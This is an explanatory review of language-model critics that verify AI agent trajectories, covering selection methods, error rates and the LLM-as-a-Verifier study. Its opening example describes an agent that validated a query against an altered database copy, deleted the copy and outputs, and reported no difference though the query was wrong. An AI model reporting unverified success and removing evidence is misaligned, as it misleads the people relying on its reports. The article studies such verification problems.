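# Language-model critics as test-time verifiers of agent trajectories: gains, limits and self-preference

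## What a critic is and what it does for an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps to complete a task in an environment such as a terminal, a web browser or a code repository. At each step, the model reads the history of the attempt and writes an action, such as a command, a click or an edit to a file. The environment carries out the action and returns a result, which is added to the history. The record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning, actions and results, is a *trajectory*. A *critic* is a model that judges an agent's work, either one step or the whole trajectory. The critic is usually a general language model, sometimes the same one that runs the agent, and it receives the record as part of its prompt. Developers use critics at test time, when the agent is doing the task rather than being trained, to decide what to keep, redo and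 submit.

A task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 jobs for agents that work at a command line, shows why the judging is hard. The agent receives a dictionary database and a slow query, and must write a faster query that produces the same output. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both ended with a faster query, and in both the agent compared outputs and reported no difference.

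Only one of the two queries was correct. In that attempt, the agent let the original query finish, which took five minutes and three seconds, and compared the result with the new query's output on the same database. In the other attempt, the agent started the original query twice and stopped it both times, the second time after five minutes and two seconds. It then copied the database, added indexes to the copy so that the original query would finish there, and compared that result with the new query's output on the original database. This comparison proves little, because the query returns only 500 rows and the database may break ties in the sort order differently on an indexed copy, and so return different rows. The agent then deleted the copy and both output files, and its query failed the benchmark's hidden test. Anyone who had only read the closing message, or only timed the new query,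 would have judged the two attempts equally good.

The hidden test is an *oracle*, the benchmark's own check of success, which the critic does not see. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a Terminal-Bench task comes with an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment where the agent works), a reference solution and a suite of tests that run automatically on the result. Such tests take effort to build. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a collection of 1,530 terminal tasks, the builders ran each suite once after the reference solution, when every test had to pass, and once on an untouched container, when every test had to fail so that an agent could not succeed by doing nothing.

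Outside a benchmark there is normally no such test. The owner of a slow query has only the agent's word that the new one is equivalent. For many other tasks it is hard to say what a test would check. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must put the cheapest opaque phone case into a shopping cart. People can usually recognise a good result, but a script needs a rule for how opaque the case must be. A critic's judgment takes the place of the missing test. When a system uses that judgment to accept, reject or rank work, the critic is a *verifier*, which Andrade and colleagues define as a function that takes a task and a trajectory and returns a number and, optionally, text or other output. The literature also uses "judge", "evaluator" and "reward model" for much the same thing.

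Oracles are imperfect too. Andrade and colleagues had to fix the oracles in VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, because some scripts misread text and others required something that wasn't part of the task. Since researchers measure a critic's accuracy by its agreement with an oracle, such errors make the measurement less accurate.

### From word problems to web agents

The method began in mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to write solutions to grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, and marked each right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct, which helped about as much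 as making the model thirty times larger. With their smaller verifier, results improved up to 400 solutions and then declined, and they suspected that a wider search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Marks based on the final answer also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps, and compared two kinds of scoring model. An *outcome reward model* learns from the final result only. A *process reward model*, or step-level reward model, learns from a label on each step. Its score for a solution is the product of the probabilities it gives the steps, so ten steps at 0.95 each score about 0.60. Picking the solution with the highest step-level score solved 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems, more than the outcome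 model or a majority vote achieved. The two large models had learned from different data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using a large model in place of the human labellers, and step-level training again gave better results.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, applied the idea to agents on websites and phones. In one version, they used GPT-4V, a model that reads images as well as text, without further training. They gave it the user's instruction, the agent's actions and the last screenshot, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. In another version, one model described the screenshot and a second reasoned from the description. Excluding a weak baseline, these evaluators agreed with the benchmark's oracle or with human judges in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. When their verdicts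 decided whether a web agent should try again, the agent's success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms, from a base of only about 16% of tasks.

### Kinds of critic

Critics differ in what they look at. An outcome critic sees the finished product, here a file containing one SQL statement. To catch the faulty query, it would have to work out from the text of two queries whether their outputs always match, which is hard when the difference lies in how ties break. A step critic sees each action as it happens, but that may not help much here either. Copying the database and adding an index to the copy were harmless; the mistake was to use the copy as the standard of comparison. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that the correctness of an agent's single action is less clear-cut than that of a step in mathematics, and developers have to estimate it from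 how attempts turn out. An agent can also make a mistake and recover, so a product of step probabilities is not well suited to scoring the whole attempt.

A trajectory critic reads the whole record, so it can consider the aborted runs, the altered copy and the deleted files together. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model that Kwok and colleagues used as critic, identified the unsound comparison in its written reasoning, but mostly gave both attempts the same mark on a five-point scale. Reading the whole record also requires a long input. Pan and colleagues found in 2024 that showing their evaluator the earlier screenshots did not improve it, and guessed that models of the time handled so much context poorly. A critic that is good at one kind of judging may also not be good at another. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats telling right answers from wrong ones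 and finding the faulty step as different properties, and calls for measuring each separately.

Critics also differ in what they return. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models with three output formats: a yes or no on the final answer, a verdict on every step, and a verdict on every step preceded by written reasons. Prompts for agent critics request similar outputs. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the critic marks each step of a trajectory correct or incorrect under one prompt, and only predicts whether the attempt succeeds under another. Kwok and colleagues put two trajectories into the same prompt and ask for a score from 1 to 20 on each, so that the critic scores and compares at once. The format limits what a system can do with the answer. A bare verdict is enough to trigger a second attempt, but not to choose between two attempts that both received a yes. Scores allow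 that choice if they are fine enough to avoid ties. To show the agent what went wrong, the critic has to write comments.

The easiest way to make a critic is to prompt an existing model with the task, the record and some criteria. Developers can also train one, which requires examples with known results. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides trained critics into discriminative verifiers, which output only a score, and generative verifiers, which write a critique or a judgment in words. Human labels for steps are expensive, so many projects produce them automatically. They let a model continue from a given step several times and count the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. This is feasible for arithmetic, but for an agent it means restoring the environment to the same state and rerunning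 the rest of the job, perhaps for many minutes each time.

The survey reports that prompted judges often do worse than trained ones on reasoning benchmarks. Kwok and colleagues counter that trained reward models depend on their training data and often fail in new domains. Both can be true, but failure in new domains probably matters more for agents, whose tasks range from databases to hospital records, than it did for word problems.

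### What a system does with the judgment

The simplest use of a critic is to choose among finished attempts. The system runs the query task five times, each time in a fresh container. The critic then rates the five trajectories, and the system submits one of them. The ratings don't change the attempts themselves. The attempts can run in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for one attempt but pays for all five.

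A critic can also steer an attempt that is still running. The agent might propose several next commands and the system run only the one the critic rates highest, or the critic might read the record at intervals and warn when the agent is drifting off task. In the failed query attempt, a warning would have been useful after the second aborted run, when the agent was about to copy the database and could still have decided to wait. Steering is harder than choosing among finished attempts because the critic has to judge before the outcome exists. But it can prevent damage that a later review can't undo, such as an agent permanently deleting files from a terminal.

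Finally, a critic can prompt revision. After the agent finishes an attempt or a draft, the critic returns an objection, and the agent tries again with that objection in its prompt. Reflexion, the method behind the gain that Pan and colleagues reported, has the agent write down its diagnosis of a failure before it retries. For the query, a one-sentence note would be enough: "The reference output came from an altered database, so run the original query to the end."

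These uses put different demands on the same model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges in three settings: reranking finished answers, guiding a beam search (which keeps several partial solutions and extends the better ones), and writing critiques for refinement. Andrade and colleagues instead distinguish offline uses, where the verifier judges finished trajectories, from online uses, where it influences the agent during execution. By their definition, Reflexion is offline because the comments reach only the next attempt.

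### Pass@1, pass@N and headroom

*Pass@1* is the average share of tasks that a single attempt solves, and *pass@N* is the share that at least one of N attempts solves. The gap between them, called the *headroom*, is the most that choosing among the attempts can gain. *Best-of-N* is meant to capture this gain by making N attempts and submitting the one that the critic rates highest.

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, and an agent attempts each five times. It succeeds five times on the first task, twice on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. Eight of the twenty attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 40%. Three of the four tasks have at least one success, so pass@5 is 75%, and the headroom is 35 points. All of the headroom is in the second and third tasks, because on the other two every attempt has the same result. Picking attempts at random would score 40% on average, and a perfect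 critic would score 75%. A critic that picked a failed attempt whenever there was one would score 25%, which is worse than picking at random.

Researchers often want the figure for fewer attempts than they have made. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the measure, and an unbiased way to estimate it, to HumanEval, an early set of programming problems. If c of N attempts at a task succeed, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains a success is

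1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. Averaging over tasks gives pass@k. For the task with two successes in five, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

Kwok and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, five times on each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. A single attempt solved about 74 tasks on average (pass@1 of 83.1%), and at least one of the five attempts succeeded on 82 tasks (pass@5 of 92.1%). When their critic chose one attempt per task, the chosen attempts solved 77 tasks (86.5%). The critic therefore added three tasks to the single-attempt average, where a perfect critic would have added eight.

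Sampling more solutions makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but doesn't necessarily improve the one that gets selected. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from models that are now old. On competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the share solved by the best selection method they tried rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods, majority voting and reward models, often failed to pick out correct solutions from among thousands of wrong ones. On software repair, where unit tests could be used to select solutions, another model resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250.

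Pass@N is a ceiling only for a critic that chooses among attempts. A critic that steers an attempt or prompts a revision changes the attempts, so it may help the agent solve a task on which all five independent attempts would have failed. It may also cause the agent to abandon a correct answer.

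## How accurate a critic must be to help

How much of the headroom a critic captures depends on how often it rejects successful trajectories and how often it accepts failed ones. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successful trajectories that it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed trajectories that it accepts. Its *precision* is the share of accepted trajectories that are successful. Precision depends on the agent as well as the critic, so it can't be calculated from TPR and FPR alone.

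Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and half of them succeed. A critic with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5 accepts 450 of the 500 successes and 250 of the 500 failures. Of the 700 attempts it accepts, 64% are correct. Now give the same critic a set of harder tasks, on which only 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. It accepts 90 successes and 450 failures, and its precision drops to 17%, although the critic is no worse than before. If p is the agent's success rate, the calculation is

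precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

A stricter critic, with the same TPR but an FPR of 0.2, does better in both cases:

| Agent's success rate | Precision with FPR 0.5 | Precision with FPR 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 82% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% |

Lenient critics exist in practice. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work together in separate roles, the verifier agents accepted 49.4% of the work that failed the benchmark's grader and rejected only 6.6% of the work that passed it.

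The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. When a critic accepts an attempt, the odds that the attempt is correct are multiplied by TPR/FPR, whatever they were before. That factor is 1.8 for the lenient critic and 4.5 for the strict one, and a critic whose TPR and FPR are equal leaves the odds unchanged. A precision of 90% means odds of nine to one. If the agent succeeds half the time, the odds start at one to one, so a critic with a TPR of 0.9 needs an FPR of 0.1 to reach that precision. If the agent succeeds one time in ten, the same critic needs an FPR of about 0.011.

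Raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 improves the odds that an accepted result is correct by only a ninth, so most of the improvement has to come from a lower FPR, even if the critic then rejects more good work. *AgentProofBench* (2026), for example, reports that on web tasks, generated checking programs accepted 77.8% of valid outcomes and 3.5% of invalid ones, while a model judging directly accepted 98.6% of valid outcomes and 31.7% of invalid ones. If the agent succeeded half the time, precision would be 96% for the programs and 76% for the model.

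### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define *verifier gain* as precision minus the agent's success rate. In the table above, the lenient critic's gain is 14 points in the top row and 7 in the bottom row, and the strict critic's is 32 and 23. The measure is meant to predict the result of *rejection sampling*, in which the system repeats the task until the critic accepts an attempt. They argue that, with no limit on attempts, the probability that the accepted answer is correct equals the critic's precision. A developer could then use one round of judging to estimate the benefit, without running the whole procedure.

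Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on twelve open models, the three smallest from each of four families, and paired every model as solver with every model as verifier. For each problem, the solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last one counted. Across the 144 pairs, verifier gain correlated with the measured improvement from this rejection sampling. The correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since the measure assumes unlimited attempts. Lu and colleagues then used the measure to compare critics from the solver's own model family with critics from other families.

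The test is good evidence that verifier gain ranks pairs roughly correctly. It is weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because two quantities can correlate well even when one is consistently larger than the other. The problems were also single questions, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, not agent tasks.

### Why pooled precision can overstate the benefit

Pooled precision is likely to overstate the gain from a critic when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent solves an easy task in 90% of attempts and a hard task in 10%, and the critic has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.5 on both. Over many attempts split equally between the two tasks, half succeed, so the pooled precision is 64%, as before. If the agent instead retries each task until the critic accepts an attempt, the accepted attempt is correct 94% of the time on the easy task and 17% of the time on the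 hard one, which averages to about 55%. The critic therefore improves the success rate by about 5 points, not the 14 that the pooled precision implies.

The pooled figure is higher because the critic accepts 86% of attempts at the easy task but only 54% at the hard one, so the easy task makes up more of the accepted work. A user who wants both tasks done gets one result for each, and the two count equally. A developer can avoid the problem by calculating precision for each task and then averaging.

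Pooling causes further trouble when the critic's error rates vary between tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined this on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 64 candidate answers per question, accepting answers by a majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 points. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one that kept each question's rates separate predicted 4.6.

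### When the system may decline to answer

Pooled precision is the right measure for a system that can choose to submit nothing. Suppose the system attempts the easy task and the hard task once each and submits only what the critic accepts. Averaged over the two tasks, the user gets a correct result 45% of the time, a wrong one 25% and nothing 30%. Without the critic, half the results would be correct and half wrong, so the critic removes half of the wrong results and a tenth of the correct ones.

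Whether the critic is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong result does. If a correct result is worth 1, no result is worth 0 and a wrong result is worth −c, the critic helps when c is above 0.2. For an agent that edits patient records, c would probably be far higher. Most benchmarks in effect set c to zero because they score a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so a critic that filters single attempts can only lower the score. Iyengar found such a drop on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. An agent's single attempts resolved 32.5% of the issues, but the system resolved 25.1% when it submitted only patches to which a model critic gave a probability of at least 0.5.

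Rejecting good work does less harm when another attempt can replace it. Iyengar's planning method uses a small labelled sample to choose how strict the critic should be. It used no critic for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

The critic may also decline to judge. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a critic for computer-use agents that reached a verdict on 82% of attempts in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. Its accuracy was 95.1% on those attempts, compared with 90.5% over all attempts. A developer could send the undecided attempts to a person.

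### Why more attempts do not remove false positives

Some verifiers, such as programs that check formal proofs, never accept a failed attempt. With such a verifier, the system can keep trying until a correct attempt is accepted, and wrongly rejecting a correct attempt only delays the result. Once the false positive rate (FPR) is above zero, retrying no longer guarantees a correct result.

For a single task, let s be the probability that the critic accepts an attempt, and b the probability that an attempt is wrong and the critic accepts it anyway. The system submits a wrong result on attempt j if the critic rejects all the earlier attempts and then accepts a wrong one, which has probability (1 − s)^(j−1)·b. Summing over all j gives b/s, a result that *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) uses for agents that resample each step until a checker accepts it. This ratio is one minus the critic's precision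 and does not depend on the number of attempts.

If the system stops after N attempts and submits nothing when the critic has rejected them all, Iyengar's formula for the chance of a correct submission is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More attempts raise only the second factor, the chance that the critic accepts at least one attempt. In the example with an easy and a hard task, the average success rate is 45% with one attempt, 53% with two and 54% with three, and it never gets much above 55%.

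*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests for the same problems as the oracle. One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, however many attempts they made.

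Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the original tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even if computing was free. Further attempts did harm because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In their mathematical model, with values taken from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The language model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that the task is hard is 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. The next attempt then has about a 15% chance of producing a correct program and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes.

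The functions were short and the models are now old, but the argument about the ceiling does not depend on either. Later work has mostly refined it. Iyengar went back to the same programming data and found that the FPR rises with the ability of the model being checked, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, though it seems to contradict the finding that weaker models produce more false positives. Both results can be true because the papers measure false positives differently. Stroebl and colleagues mostly measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, then 85% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 97%, because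 it writes far fewer wrong programs even though more of them escape detection proportionally.

So a developer who upgrades the agent can't assume that the critic's old error rates still apply. For critics that return a score, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar compared two Llama models on competition mathematics, using 19 reward models as critics. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers.

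Another possible remedy is to judge the same attempt several times. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote over repeated checks of one answer makes errors exponentially rarer, and notes that drawing new answers has no such guarantee. The proof requires the checks to be independent, but model judges often make the same mistakes. On the competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority of nine judge calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% for a single call, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. The ratio of TPR to FPR fell slightly, and the share of problems solved barely changed. The extra calls helped on GPQA, as described above, because the majority rejected more of the wrong answers.

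### Accepting against ranking

So far the critic has judged whether each attempt is good enough. When it chooses among several attempts at the same task, only the order of its scores matters. Suppose a critic gives every failed attempt 9 out of 10 and every successful one 10. With a pass mark of 8, its FPR is 100% and it is useless as a filter, but it still ranks every successful attempt above every failed one.

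A critic may also look accurate over a whole benchmark because it scores easy tasks high and hard ones low, yet be poor at telling apart two attempts at the same task. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the critic scores a correct attempt above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For a critic of software patches, Iyengar found 0.79 when the two attempts could come from any issues and 0.75 when they came from the same issue, which is the relevant comparison for choosing among attempts.

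Ranking also has a limit. As the number of attempts grows, the winner comes from the very top of the critic's score range, so accuracy depends on the share of those top-scoring attempts that are correct. That share can be higher or lower than the share correct among all the attempts the critic would accept. On the competition mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers gave 86–93% correct, against about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43% correct, less than a single judge call. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 solutions is consistent with this limit.

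*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses rejection sampling and best-of-N through the critic's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It proves that rejection sampling beats best-of-N for the same amount of compute, and that the two reach the same accuracy when compute is unlimited. It also shows that results with little compute generally do not predict results with a lot, so a critic that performs well with four attempts may perform less well with a hundred. But in Iyengar's software tests, picking the top score beat every fixed threshold tested from two attempts upwards. The results are probably compatible, since Iyengar tried only a few thresholds and gave both methods the same number of attempts, whereas rejection sampling can save compute by stopping early.

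When all five attempts fail, a system that only ranks them still submits the top-ranked one. Tasks on which the agent usually fails therefore need a critic whose acceptance is good evidence that an attempt succeeded.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Critics are attractive partly because checking work seems easier than doing it, an idea that *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls "verification asymmetry". If it holds, even the agent's own model might make a useful critic. But this assumes that there is a definite criterion of success, that the critic has the information and ability to apply it, and that applying it takes less work than producing the result.

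A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check because the rules are fixed and the whole answer is visible. Checking takes one pass through the rows, columns and boxes, while solving a large puzzle can require a very long search. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models, uses this difference in its Sudoku environment, which checks grids without containing any program that could solve the puzzles.

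Suppose an agent must buy the cheapest phone case on a shopping site. The criterion is clear, but the trajectory shows only the pages the agent opened. If one of them lists a cheaper case, the critic can reject the purchase. If none does, a cheaper case may still be on a page the agent never visited. The critic would have to repeat the search to rule this out, and the search was most of the task. A critic that only reads the record can therefore sometimes refute the purchase but seldom confirm it. If it accepts whenever it finds nothing wrong, its FPR will be high.

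When the case must also be opaque, as in the example from Andrade and colleagues, the criterion is incomplete. Someone could write it out in full, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that this is no longer checking. Judging an answer against a specification may be easy, but writing a complete specification from scratch is the same kind of task as producing the answer.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the idea as the *generation–verification gap*. This is the average quality of a model's answers after weighting them by the critic's scores, minus their average quality before weighting. If the weights only accept or reject answers, the gap is close to verifier gain. However, the weighting is within each question, so easy questions do not count for more than hard ones.

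Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models without chat training and had the same models judge them. On factual questions, selecting answers by these judgments raised accuracy by less than one point at every model size, including for a model with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% correctly. Recognising the right answer apparently took the same knowledge as producing it. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing, even though checking a grid is simple. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting by its own judgments added 17 points. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in training but little Sudoku, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

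Lu and colleagues found a similar division with newer models. Verifier gain was larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on knowledge questions. It was also small for matrix multiplication, where checking the product offers no shortcut over computing it.

When Song and colleagues used different models to answer and to judge, the gap was wider with larger judges and narrower with larger answering models, whose mistakes were harder to detect. A small critic may therefore give a large agent no gain.

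## Choosing among finished trajectories

When a critic chooses among several attempts at one task, it has to score good attempts above bad ones that look similar. A prompted judge often fails because it gives a good attempt and a bad one the same score. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 26.7% of comparisons between a successful and a failed Terminal-Bench trajectory. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which Kwok and colleagues first posted in April 2026 and described in full that July, gets finer-grained scores from the same model without training it.

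### From a mark to an expected score

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. Suppose a critic marks two attempts from 1 to 5. For the first attempt, it gives 5 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40%. For the second, the probabilities are 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge would give both attempts a 5, the more probable mark. LLM-as-a-Verifier instead uses these probabilities to calculate the expected mark, which is 4.6 for the first attempt and 4.9 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

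Kwok and colleagues apply this to the twenty-level scores that they request for two trajectories at a time. The critic answers with letters rather than numbers, which makes it possible to read a probability for every level. They repeat this K times for each of C criteria, and the score of a trajectory is

R = (1 / CK) · Σ p(g) · φ(g),

where φ(g) is the numerical value of level g, p(g) is the probability that the critic gives it, and the sum runs over all levels, repetitions and criteria.

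On the slow-query task, where one attempt compared outputs soundly and the other did not, Kwok and colleagues had Gemini score the two attempts against each other a hundred times. With written marks from 1 to 5, Gemini gave the correct attempt the higher mark 12 times and tied the two the other 88 times. Expected marks on the same scale removed the ties, and the correct attempt scored higher 69 times and lower 31 times. With twenty levels instead of five, those counts were 77 and 23.

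A system that must submit one of the two attempts can break ties at random. The five-point written marks would then have selected the correct query about 56% of the time, so the expected score's 77% should be compared with 56% rather than 12%. However, the expected score always picks a winner, even when the evidence is weak, whereas a tie in the written marks could have prompted the developer to look at both queries. When the written marks did differ, they always favored the correct query.

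How a test counts ties also affects the general results. Token probabilities aren't available for some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For these, Kwok and colleagues pass the closed model's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and calculate an expected score from the probabilities of Gemini's scores. On pairs of Terminal-Bench trajectories, this method was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written scores. But GPT-5.5 tied on 10.9% of the pairs, and the test counted every tie as an error. Breaking those ties at random would have brought GPT-5.5 to about 80.3%. After sixteen repetitions, the same adjustment gives 81.6% for the written scores and 81.2% for the Gemini method. In this test, the expected score was no better than chance at breaking ties, perhaps because a weaker model was doing the scoring.

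The same restriction affected *Opera* (2026), a study of critics for coding agents. The study includes LLM-as-a-Verifier among its baselines, but when GPT-5.6 is the critic, it uses the written score because the model's probabilities are unavailable. That comparison therefore omits the method's defining feature, its use of probabilities.

### Repeated scoring and separate criteria

The finer score is one of three changes that Kwok and colleagues make to the ordinary judge. They also score each pair several times and average the results. As with repeated verdicts, averaging does not remove errors that the critic makes every time, and each further repetition helped less. Finally, they replace the single question of whether an attempt is correct with three narrower ones: whether it meets every requirement of the task, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs and tool results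 are free of signs of failure.

They tested each change on pairs drawn from 200 Terminal-Bench trajectories, counting how often the successful trajectory scored higher than the failed one.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 score levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repetitions | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| From one criterion to three combined | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

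The starting point in the first row is presumably a critic that uses only its most probable score, since a scale with only one level couldn't separate anything. The rows begin at different accuracies, evidently because the baseline for one change already includes some of the others, so the gains can't be added up to nine or ten points. The best result is only 5.2 points above the worst, and it still puts more than one pair in five in the wrong order.

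### The tournament

With more than two attempts, the system has to combine many comparisons. Comparing every pair of N attempts takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five attempts and 190 for twenty. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a two-round tournament.

In the first round, the system arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its neighbours. Every attempt appears once as the first trajectory in the prompt and once as the second, so a critic that favours one position doesn't favour any attempt. The k attempts with the best results become *pivots*. In the second round, the system compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another. The total is at most

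N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. For twenty attempts and three pivots that comes to 74, fewer if the second round skips pairs that the ring already covered.

Each comparison splits a win between two attempts. The system rescales their scores to lie between 0 and 1, then uses the difference to calculate the preferred attempt's share as 1/(1 + e^−(difference)). Since the difference can't exceed 1, the preferred attempt gets at most 73% of the win and the other gets at least 27%. The system submits the attempt with the highest average share over its comparisons.

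To measure how much accuracy is lost by making fewer comparisons, Kwok and colleagues collected twenty attempts per Terminal-Bench task from a weaker agent setup, in which a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs raised this to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons. One pivot reached 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons, and nine pivots reached 67.1% with 9,630. V1, an earlier and simpler pairwise method, reached 65.5% with 9,800. V1 therefore achieved most of the improvement over a single attempt, and the new method with nine pivots added 1.6 points using about as many comparisons.

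The tournament matters less for small pools. With three attempts, the ring already includes every pair. Each comparison in the main experiments takes 24 critic calls (eight repetitions of three criteria), so comparing every pair among five attempts takes 240 calls, each containing two complete trajectories. The critic was a cheap model, but this is still a lot of text when trajectories are long.

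### Selection results

On Terminal-Bench, the critic raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%, a net gain of only three tasks. The ceiling was 92.1%, so the critic recovered 3.4 of a possible 9.0 points, or about 38%.

Kwok and colleagues took one attempt at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which solved 76.8%, 75.8% and 75.8% of the tasks, an average of 76.1%. A perfect choice among the three attempts would have solved 84.4%. The attempts Gemini 2.5 Flash chose solved 78.2%, a gain of 2.1 points over the average, or about 25% of the 8.3 points that a perfect choice would have gained.

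A developer with access to all three models could have run only Claude Opus 4.5, so that model's score is a better baseline than the average. The critic's choices scored just 1.4 points higher, or seven tasks in 500, and the developer has to pay for two more attempts and the judging. Terminal-Bench is a better test of the critic because all five attempts came from the same model in the same setup.

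MedAgentBench tests agents on medical tasks in a simulated electronic health record system, where they retrieve patient information and look up guidelines. Claude Opus 4.8 made five attempts at each task. Its average success rate was 70.2%, and submitting the attempt the critic chose raised this to 73.3%. The gain is about as large as on Terminal-Bench.

Kwok and colleagues also tested the method on robots, but measured the accuracy of the critic's judgments rather than the robots' success. The critic, Qwen 3.6 35B, compared two videos of a robot following the same instruction and chose the one it judged to show more progress. With eight scorings, its choices matched the labels on 87.4% of 500 pairs, compared with 81.5% with a single scoring. The same model reached 70.8% when it gave ordinary written marks. RoboReward-8B, a model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, reached 81.4%. This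 is better evidence for the expected score than the GPT-5.5 comparison, but it doesn't show how much a robot would improve by using the critic.

Some of the evidence that the method carries over to other agents is more informative than the rest. With Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent setup called Terminus-Kira, selection from five attempts reached 79.4%, compared with an official single-attempt result of 74.7%. With GPT-5.3-Codex in another setup, Terminus-2, selection reached 71.2%, but this is compared with results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex's own success rate without selection is not given, so the critic's contribution is unknown. Kwok and colleagues also claim first place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but a ranking is likewise weak evidence of what a critic contributes when the entry combines the selection method with a strong agent.

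On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of repair tasks, a single attempt solved 23.5% of the tasks. Selecting among attempts with an ordinary judge that scored each one on its own raised this to 29.7%, and selecting with LLM-as-a-Verifier raised it to 33.0%. About two thirds of LLM-as-a-Verifier's 9.5-point gain therefore came from using any critic at all, rather than from its particular method.

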